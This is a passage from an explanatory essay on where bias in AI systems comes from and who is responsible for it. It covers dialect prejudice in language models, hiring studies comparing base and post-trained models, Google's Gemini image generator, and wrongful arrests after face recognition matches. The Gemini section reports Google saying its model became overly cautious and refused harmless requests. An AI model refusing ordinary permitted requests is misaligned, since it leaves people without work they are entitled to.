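| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions with no mention of gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts, with no mention of gender | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is so low partly because many captions specify gender. For captions that don't, the figure was 2.05. The 4.35 is an average over prompts that gave very different results. It was 1.11 for "a photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "a portrait photo of", and nobody has explained the difference. Stable Diffusion also processes prompts with a component trained on unpublished data, which may add its own bias.

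These results support LeCun's general claim, since most of the apparent amplification was already in the captions, but they give less support to his remedy. If a developer collected 1,000 pictures each of female and male mechanics, and people captioned them as they do now, the captions for 320 of the women and 700 of the men would not mention gender. A generator that learned this perfectly would draw a woman only 31 percent of the time when asked for "a mechanic", so the developer would have to balance the captions as well as the people.

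### Gemini's pictures of people

A developer can also try to correct such a skew after pretraining, as Google did with its chatbot Gemini, which could generate pictures using a model called Imagen 2. The pictures caused an outcry in February 2024. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

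The next day, Google senior vice-president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known failures of image generators. He said users around the world who asked for football players or someone walking a dog would probably want to see a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He added that the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

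By this account, a product decision caused the skew. No plausible collection of historical pictures would lead a generator to draw racially mixed Viking crews. A defender of LeCun could answer that Google needed the tuning only because generators trained on web pictures draw too narrow a range of people. That is probably true, but it does not explain why the tuning went wrong. Raghavan does not say whether "tuning" meant further training, hidden instructions or both, so outsiders cannot tell from his post which stage failed.

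The episode also shows that equal frequencies are a suitable goal only when a request leaves open what kind of person to show, as with "someone walking a dog". The generator has to distinguish such requests from those for a particular kind of person or for people in a historical setting.

### Prejudice against African American English

Language models can treat people differently even when nobody mentions a group. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared paired texts in African American English and standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into a phrase such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy".

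For texts with matching meanings, the association between a word x and the dialect is the average over all pairs of

log [ P(x | African American English text) / P(x | standard English text) ]

If "lazy" is twice as likely after the first text as after the second, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The words the models most associated with African American English were more negative than the stereotypes of African Americans that American students had reported in any comparable survey since 1933. In invented trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models chose conviction in 68.7 percent of cases for African American English and 62.1 percent for standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death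 penalty in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They rated the words each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompts named the group, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 when dialect alone indicated it, and the smaller change could be due to chance. They write that human feedback "exacerbates" the gap between open and hidden prejudice. The gap did grow, but because open prejudice decreased. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are separate commercial products, so feedback may not be the only difference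 between them.

Hofmann and colleagues think the prejudice comes from web text, which includes parodies of the dialect. Developers filter out open racism and train against it, but the usual feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Filtering may even make the prejudice worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that filters disproportionately remove African American Language, which makes up as little as 0.007 to 0.18 percent of the documents in major datasets. If so, developers' filters cause part of the imbalance in the data.

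Newer models still respond to dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) asked six models, including Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1, whether social media posts in African American English were positive or negative in tone. To rule out translation errors, the study translated each post into standard English and back, and kept only the posts whose label was the same after the round trip. For 13 to 48 percent of these, depending on the model, the standard English version got a different label. This shows that the models respond differently to the two dialects, though not that they always label African American English more negatively.

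In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of human feedback more strictly by training one base model, Llama 3 8B, with three preference methods. They then repeated part of the experiment with Mistral. The models' associations with explicitly named racial groups shifted, but their associations with dialect barely did. Changing the preference dataset, training for three times as long, or translating the preference data into African American English did not change the overall pattern. The two base models started with different patterns, and each largely kept its own after training.

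This is good evidence that dialect bias comes from pretraining, which supports LeCun's general claim. However, Barnhart and colleagues used far less post-training than a large company would. The bias in Llama 3 was also less one-sided than in Hofmann's models, since Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English.

### The same models before and after post-training

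Where applications do name a group, post-training has a much larger effect. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had language models judge invented candidates for 177 occupations. Ten of the models came in two versions, one only pretrained and one also post-trained. The table compares how often the models chose candidates who were identical except for their group, calculated from the changes the paper reports.

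| Candidates | Pretraining only | With post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 3% more often | 13% more often |
| Black people, compared with white people | 2% more often | 10% more often |
| Disabled people, compared with others | 3% less often | 8% less often |

Post-training therefore increased the effects of gender, race and disability, but base models hardly follow instructions and largely ignored the candidates' qualifications too. Post-training raised the weight of every qualification by 235 to 352 percent. The effects of gender and race grew more than that, by about 400 percent, while the effect of disability grew by 152 percent. The penalty for disabled candidates may have grown partly because the post-trained model responds more to everything in an application.

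Wang and colleagues also looked for a cause in Olmo 3's post-training data. In the safety portion, 4.6 percent of the examples mentioned disability, compared with 5.8 percent for gender and 5.1 percent for race. Examples that argued for a group's equality were 34 percent less common for disability than for gender, and 40 percent less common than for race. These gaps fit the pattern in hiring, but confirming that the data is the cause would require retraining the model with more examples about disability, which the researchers did not do.

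In one hiring test, an older chatbot model favoured white names, while most newer ones favoured Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted applications with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. An earlier field experiment with 108 large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference, including GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026. Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the change, but they tested only one model from 2023 and no base models.

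In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026), German participants and 11 language models played landlords and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. The human participants rated transgender women 0.21 points lower than non-transgender men with otherwise identical applications. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated transgender women 0.18 points lower than those men, while the post-trained version rated them 0.05 points higher. These results do not show that post-training has replaced prejudice with favouritism.

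Weeber and colleagues then gave the models questions that could not be answered from the information provided, and scored how far their wrong guesses followed stereotypes, with zero meaning no preference. They say that base models are more biased on this test, but their figures are mixed. Post-training lowered the score of Qwen 3 8B from 12.0 to 4.3 but raised that of Mistral 7B from 2.2 to 11.9. Llama 3.1 70B scored 6.1 both before and after, though its score for stereotypes about age rose from 23.7 to 32.1. A model that guesses at random also scores about zero, so Mistral's low first score may be weak evidence that it was less biased. Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger the polite behaviour that models learn in post-training, but they did not test this directly.

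Two other studies reach opposite conclusions about where bias comes from, and neither is mainly about demographic groups. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked the base and post-trained versions of seven models which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in an invented dispute. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China, while the post-trained version favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model's view of China in the direction expected from the developer's home country. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have preferences their questions did not reveal. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes cognitive biases (errors of judgment that people also make) mainly to pretraining, but the study fine-tuned only two base models on two sets of instructions.

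Together, the experiments suggest that pretraining supplies the associations that appear when a prompt only implies a group, and that post-training has more influence over the output when the prompt names the group. Balancing the post-training examples may therefore leave the associations from pretraining in place. Arriagada-Bruneau (2026), in *Bias in the Machine?*, describes a study of language models that recommended research grants. Bias against Black applicants persisted after the researchers balanced the fine-tuning data and removed explicit signs of identity, and balancing sometimes lowered the recommendations for Asian and Hispanic applicants.

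### Whether preferences are data or design

Post-training also uses data, although Bladon and Bent's title contrasts humans with data. Preference training often uses a *reward model*, whose training data are people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model learns to score any answer to a prompt, and the chatbot's training then raises the average score of its answers. The same choices therefore also determine the chatbot's objective. LeCun listed data and objective as separate causes of bias in 2020, and preference judgments belong to both.

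A reward model can add errors. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. When a program translated the texts into African American Language, accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, a statistically significant drop for 12 of the models. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, and a reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN when the texts were in mainstream English, but reversed that ranking when they were translated.

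All 17 models also scored mainstream English above machine translations into African American Language, but this may partly reflect clumsy translation. On human-written pairs, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no clear difference. The evidence that reward models are less accurate on the dialect is therefore stronger than the evidence that they score it lower, although the accuracy test also used machine translations.

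If the people who made the choices were unrepresentative or misjudged the dialect, a developer can change the data by recruiting others. But the developer also decides which prompts the judges see, what instructions they get and how strongly their choices affect the chatbot. LeCun argued in 2020 that data is the primary source of bias because engineers no longer design features by hand. Post-training weakens that argument, because engineers again shape the system's behaviour by hand when they commission examples. Preference judgments are data in the sense that changing them changes the model, but attributing bias to them does not absolve the designers.

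### LeCun's later case for open models

LeCun's later public remarks focus more on who controls AI systems than on what datasets contain. In March 2024, the month after Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he saw the concentration of power through proprietary AI as "a much bigger danger than everything else". He favors open models, which anyone can download and adapt, as the solution. He and a colleague had already pressed inside Meta for the open release of the company's Llama 2 model, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

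He made the case again in a keynote speech at the United Nations Open Source Week in June 2026. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports on the speech, and *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) summarises part of it as a warning that exaggerated fears of AI could lead to regulation that destroys open alternatives.

These remarks are compatible with the claim that data are the primary source of bias, but they place the remedy in the market rather than the training set. If one company's choices suit some people badly, others can build an assistant that suits them better. This remedy fits post-trained chatbots better than equalising frequencies in the training data does, because much of a chatbot's behaviour depends on what its developer decides to reward.

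Studies disagree on whether having many models would bring varied biases. Bladon and Bent found that models from different countries leaned in different directions, which supports LeCun. Wang and colleagues found much the same advantages for women and Black candidates across developers, so switching models might make little difference to an employer's results. Openness has a clearer benefit for research. Barnhart and colleagues could retrain Llama 3 and Mistral only because the developers had released the models, and researchers could trace Olmo 3's behaviour through its training stages only because its developer had published the data as well as the model.

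## Who is responsible for a biased system

Finding the step where a bias enters a system does not settle who should have prevented it, or whether anyone should have built the system. Gebru's objection to LeCun was largely about these questions. She and Emily Denton, another Google researcher, had given a tutorial on them at the CVPR conference, which ran from 14 to 19 June and ended two days before LeCun's first tweet, according to the dates in AIhub's *Tutorial on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in computer vision* (2020).

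### Harm from accurate systems

In her part of the tutorial, Gebru asked whom computer vision benefits and whom it harms. She said many people now accepted that datasets should be more diverse, but "that's kind of where the understanding has stopped", according to Synced. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* quotes her main message, that fairness is "not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", but also about society.

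Suppose a city trains its street cameras on balanced data until they recognise people of every group equally well. The cameras can still harm people, depending on who controls them and whom they watch. If the police point them mainly at protesters or at one neighbourhood, better recognition makes it harder for those people to go unobserved. More training photographs would not prevent that harm, because the recognition already works.

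Gebru and Denton (2024) develop the argument at book length in *Beyond Fairness in Computer Vision*. They sort the harms of computer vision into five kinds, which can overlap. The table adds an example of each and an estimate of the effect of balancing the groups in the training data.

| Kind of harm | Example | Effect of balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | An image tool turns Black people white | Often reduces it |
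| Quality of service | A door fails to recognise staff with darker skin | Often reduces it |
| Allocative | A health score passes over sick Black patients | Little, if the score predicts the wrong thing |
| Interpersonal | A stalker identifies a stranger from a photograph | None, or makes it worse |
| Social system | The police track everyone in a neighbourhood | None, or makes it worse |

Some research has a harmful aim from the start. In the talk *Computer Vision*, Gebru (2021) gave the examples of work that claims to detect people's sexuality from profile pictures, or "violent individuals" from drone footage. Gebru and Denton want researchers to consider not building some systems at all.

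The argument proves that an accurate system can still be harmful, but not that computer vision is harmful in general. Gebru and Denton don't claim that it is, and they praise a study that used satellite pictures to examine the effects of discriminatory policies and an app that helps farmers check their plants' health.

### Robert Williams and the wrongful arrests since

On 24 June 2020, three days after LeCun's first tweet, *The New York Times* reported that Detroit police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, that January. A face recognition search had matched him to a security video of someone stealing watches. The case is a test of Gebru's argument because the system made a mistake and also served a purpose that many people object to.

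The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which sued Detroit on his behalf, counts similar cases in the United States. An early count found at least seven, nearly all involving Black people. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, listed 14 in April 2026, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number at 15 in June. Both figures are higher than the "at least nine" that the Federation of American Scientists gave for March. The true number is probably higher still, since police do not always reveal that they used face recognition.

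Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth person on the list and no relation that anyone has reported, spent six months in jail for bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler describe how it happened:

1. A bank's investigator emailed pictures of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators.
2. Somebody on the list ran a face recognition search and sent back her name and photograph.
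3. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her.
4. Detectives compared the pictures by eye, thought they looked alike and obtained warrants. They did not check whether she, an Oklahoma resident, had been in Maryland at the time.

Better training data might have made the algorithm more accurate, and a more accurate algorithm might have returned no match at step 2. But checking her whereabouts at step 4 would probably have cleared her no matter which algorithm the searcher had used.

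Other cases follow the same pattern. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the suspect. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the suspect. In at least seven cases, the police put the matched person's photograph in a line-up for a witness. This is a poor check because the software picks people who resemble the suspect, usually more closely than the others in the line-up do.

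Some dispute that demographic bias is still a serious problem in face recognition. *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition* (Baker, 2022) attributes the gaps between groups largely to "a couple of technical issues" and points to recent improvements. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that the absolute differences between groups are often below 1 percent, although the relative gaps are often large. Many algorithms recognise 98 to 99 percent of people in every group at a setting that limits false matches to 0.03 percent.

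That may be good enough for an office door, which compares two photographs. A police search compares one photograph with a whole database. At a false match rate of 0.03 percent, a search of a million photographs would return about 300 innocent people. If the rate were ten times as high for one group, a search of a million photographs of its members would return about 3,000. Better data might cut the 3,000 to 300, which would end the inequality but still leave the police with 300 wrong names. The police can use a stricter setting or look only at the closest faces, but if the culprit is not in the database, even the closest face is an innocent person's.

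Better data could therefore have prevented some of the arrests, probably more of Black people than of others, but it would not have made the officers check. Kimberlee Williams is white, so a shortage of Black faces in the training data is unlikely to explain her arrest. The Federation of American Scientists seems about right in calling such errors "as much human as machine".

Gebru worried most about harm from correct matches, which none of these cases involves. In *Power, Harms, and Data*, Loukides (2020) finds it hard to imagine a face recognition program, however accurate, that nobody would abuse. A supporter of police face recognition could answer that correct matches also solve crimes, and that elected lawmakers should decide when the police may use the technology. That position is reasonable, but it leaves lawmakers with a decision that has nothing to do with training data.

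### Researchers and engineers

Synced reports that on the first day of the dispute, LeCun wrote that bias does far more damage in a product people use than in a published paper, and suggested that engineers, more than researchers, needed to be careful in choosing data. Publishing a method does not by itself get anyone arrested, and its inventors often cannot foresee who will use it. An engineer who builds a product from the method knows more about the product's users and can test it on people like them.

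Deborah Raji disagreed, telling The Verge that failing to test PULSE on people of colour was "astounding" negligence. She also said she could not understand how the head of an industrial laboratory, whose research regularly ends up in products, could overlook "the role that research has in setting up norms for engineering deployments". LeCun replied that he had "absolutely never, ever said or even hinted" that research plays no such role. He mentioned groups he had helped set up to work on fairness and safety, including the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and other organisations.

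LeCun's defence is valid, since he could ask engineers to take more care without excusing researchers. But Raji argues that engineers inherit researchers' choices, and the history of PULSE supports her. The Duke team used Nvidia's existing generator, and Bomze then built a public demo from the team's code. Each step relied on choices others had already made, so an engineer at the last step could have changed the data only by starting again.

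Sachit Menon and Alex Damian, two of the researchers behind PULSE, defended themselves in The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020), saying they had been undergraduates at the time. They said they had picked StyleGAN because it gave the best results and CelebA because other researchers used it to test upsampling. Researchers do need shared tests. If every team tested on its own pictures, nobody could tell whether a method had scored well because it was better or because its pictures were easier.

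This justifies testing on CelebA, but not on CelebA alone. Damian accepted this, saying that a test set with more people of colour would have revealed the problem. Such a test would have taken little computing time. The team did 3,500 runs on FairFace pictures after the outcry, and at five seconds a run, these take about five hours on one graphics processor.

Charles Isbell gave another reason not to leave the matter to engineers. In a tweet that The Gradient collected, he wrote that when researchers do not examine the assumptions in an algorithm's design, it becomes harder for the engineer "to even understand the implications of later decisions". TWIML's *Bias in AI*, an essay accompanying a podcast interview with Raji, adds that designers often give up accuracy on a small group for a better average without noticing they have made a decision.

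Raji, Loukides and VentureBeat also blamed the make-up of the teams that build such systems. Loukides admits that it might not have occurred to him to test an upsampling program on a Black person's face. This explanation is plausible, but a more diverse team doesn't guarantee that someone will run the right test and act on the result. Menon is Indian, and he told The Register that PULSE often made him white when the team tried it on him. The original paper still reported tests on a collection of mostly white faces.

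### Model cards and the case against using faces

Researchers can pass on what they know about a system through a model card, like the one the PULSE team added to its paper. Gebru helped introduce the format in 2019. A card reports how well a system works for separate groups, such as women or people with darker skin, and for combinations, such as women with darker skin. An engineer who reads that a system fails for darker-skinned women can choose another system or collect more data before releasing a product.

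The Gradient praised the authors for adding the card, which answers part of Isbell's complaint. But a card only helps if people act on it. According to Yu and Wessler, American police officers have arrested people on the basis of face recognition results, despite department policies and official disclaimers warning that such a result is not sufficient grounds for an arrest.

A card also comes after the decision to build the system. Fabian Offert, a humanities scholar who studies machine vision, objected to using faces for this kind of work. Researchers could have avoided them. Jalal and colleagues later learned a good deal about PULSE using images of cats and dogs, where mistakes harm no one. Face upsampling is harder to justify because its output looks like evidence about a real person, although most of it is invented.

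Loukides has a different worry, that a well-trained PULSE would undo the pixelation people use to hide faces in photographs. He is mistaken, because PULSE invents a face and so cannot reveal who was in the picture. The danger is that somebody might believe it can. A police officer could put the invented face through a recognition search and get the name of a person who happens to resemble it. Training PULSE on balanced data would spread that risk more evenly between groups without removing it.

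### Where a bias sits and who answers for it

Stinson argues that people who sort cases into "biased data", "biased people" and "biased algorithms" are mixing up two questions. The first is where in a system the bias occurs, which may be in the choice of problem, the data collection, the algorithm's design, or the building or use of the model. The second is who, if anyone, is morally or legally responsible. The people who gathered a biased dataset may or may not have behaved badly, and programmers who meant well may still have built a biased model.

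For the second question, Stinson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Heather Douglas. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have known about. Stinson's example of negligence is a 2016 paper by Wu and Zhang that claimed to predict "criminality" from photographs of faces. Wu and Zhang apparently expected no harm, but they could easily have found out that similar ideas had a shameful history in eugenics, and that courts and police do not convict people evenhandedly. The Toronto school boards that sorted pupils by surname are a harder case, because it is not obvious that they should have foreseen the result.

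Sometimes no individual is at fault for a bias, even though it did not arise by chance. Stinson traces the shortage of Black and female faces in vision datasets to causes such as who gets to study computer science and where research money goes.

Her distinction explains much of the misunderstanding in June 2020. When LeCun wrote that the bias in PULSE "clearly comes from the data", he was saying where the bias was. His critics heard a statement about responsibility, partly because "the data" doesn't identify anyone. His remark about engineers was about responsibility, which made their reading more natural. When he then protested that he had never blamed data *only*, he was again talking about where the bias was, while Gebru, who had written about harms, was still asking who was responsible.

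Both sides could have been right. Even if the portraits had caused all of the bias in PULSE, Raji could still have called the team negligent for not testing it on other faces. *Gender Shades* had come out two years earlier, so the team had reason to know that face systems can fail people with darker skin. If the search had caused all of the bias instead, a team that had tested carefully and published the results would have deserved little blame.

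In practice, the two questions are less separate than Stinson suggests. Whoever controls the stage where a bias occurs is usually best placed to remove it, so finding the source helps to show who can act, though not who was at fault. Nvidia could have gathered other portraits, while the Duke team could more easily have changed the search or the tests. The Duke team told The Register that it had written to Nvidia's researchers about the problem and received no answer.

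### How experts on health AI divide the responsibility

People who work on medical AI disagree in similar ways. *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* (Aquino, Carter and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 72 of them, including 22 clinicians, 17 regulatory experts and 10 developers. Most thought bias was a problem. A small group accepted that it existed but did not think it made AI ethically worse than biased doctors, and another denied that it occurred in medicine, or at least in Australia. One clinician said that "a rib fracture is a rib fracture" whatever the patient's colour.

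Those who wanted something done about bias disagreed about who should do it. Some, mainly developers and data scientists, placed the responsibility outside their field. One developer said that the scientific remedy was to have enough samples from every group, but that getting them "is outside science and technology really". Like LeCun, this developer treated bias as a shortage of data, but left the data to society rather than, as LeCun did, to engineers. Others, from a range of professions, thought that everyone involved, including developers, shared the responsibility.

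Aquino and colleagues found no relation between how seriously interviewees took bias and whom they held responsible. This fits Stinson's view that the two issues are separate. But the interviews cannot show how common each opinion is, because the researchers chose people for the variety of their views and did not ask everyone the same questions.

The researchers favor shared responsibility. They rely on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who argues that people can be responsible for putting something right without being to blame for it. On this view, people are accountable for what they ought to have known and what they ought to be able to control. A developer who did not cause racial inequality in hospitals can still be obliged to check whether her software makes it worse. This seems a better account than one based on blame alone, because when many people have passed a bias along, each can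 truthfully say that somebody else started it.

Fricker's principle does not settle how much each person ought to control. One of the regulatory experts explained why more data is not always the answer. If developers add more darker-skinned faces to the training data and those people "will be policed more aggressively, that's really hard to justify", the expert said. A developer may control the dataset but have no say in how the police act.

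### What laws and standards require

American rules on face recognition mostly govern how the police use it. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use altogether. The settlement of Robert Williams's case bars Detroit police from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has passed a similar law. Such a rule would have stopped several of the wrongful arrests without any change to the software.

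Courts have begun to consider whether individual officers are responsible. Alain Vizcay Osorio sued a Kentucky detective who had arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in November. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found that the detective, who denies wrongdoing, was not immune from the suit at this stage. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes another suit, brought by a woman who spent six months in jail after her arrest on a warrant obtained by North Dakota police. She alleges that the police treated a match as sufficient grounds.

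Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for the data used in high-risk systems, a category that includes many police uses of face recognition. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also examine the data for biases and consider what the data are supposed to measure, which would cover a mistake like using the cost of care to measure illness.

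The Act goes beyond Article 10, which might be enough if LeCun's general claim fully explained bias. It adds duties on risk management, accuracy and human oversight, and gives the organisations that use a system duties of their own. Before anyone acts on a match from a system that identifies people at a distance, at least two competent people must confirm it separately, although the law allows exceptions for the police. When the police search recorded footage, they may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on the match alone. These rules address the failures in the American arrests more directly than Article 10 does.

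The Act also bans some practices regardless of how good the data are, such as building face databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. That ban has applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as policing, they would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

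The Act's treatment of researchers and engineers is closer to LeCun's position than to Raji's. It exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a university team could publish a tool like PULSE without meeting Article 10. A company that built a high-risk product from the tool would have to meet all the duties, even if it had no access to the original data.

In 2022 NIST, which tests face recognition algorithms, published voluntary guidance on bias, Special Publication 1270. It divides bias into three categories. *Systemic* bias comes from the practices of institutions, *statistical and computational* bias from data and algorithms, and *human* bias from the way people think. All three can contribute to one wrongful arrest. Past policing may have put more Black people's photographs in a database, the algorithm may confuse Black faces more often, and a detective may trust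 the match too much. LeCun's remedy of equalising frequencies addresses only statistical and computational bias.

Arriagada-Bruneau, who cites the NIST guidance, concludes that organisations should manage bias as a permanent condition rather than treat it as a defect they can eliminate. This would require institutions that keep reviewing how a system works in its setting. The approach is sensible for police face recognition, since even a perfectly balanced algorithm would still return innocent people who look like the suspect. But an organisation could also use "management" as an excuse to leave a fixable fault in place. Years of review by the health algorithm's manufacturer would have helped patients less than the new label.
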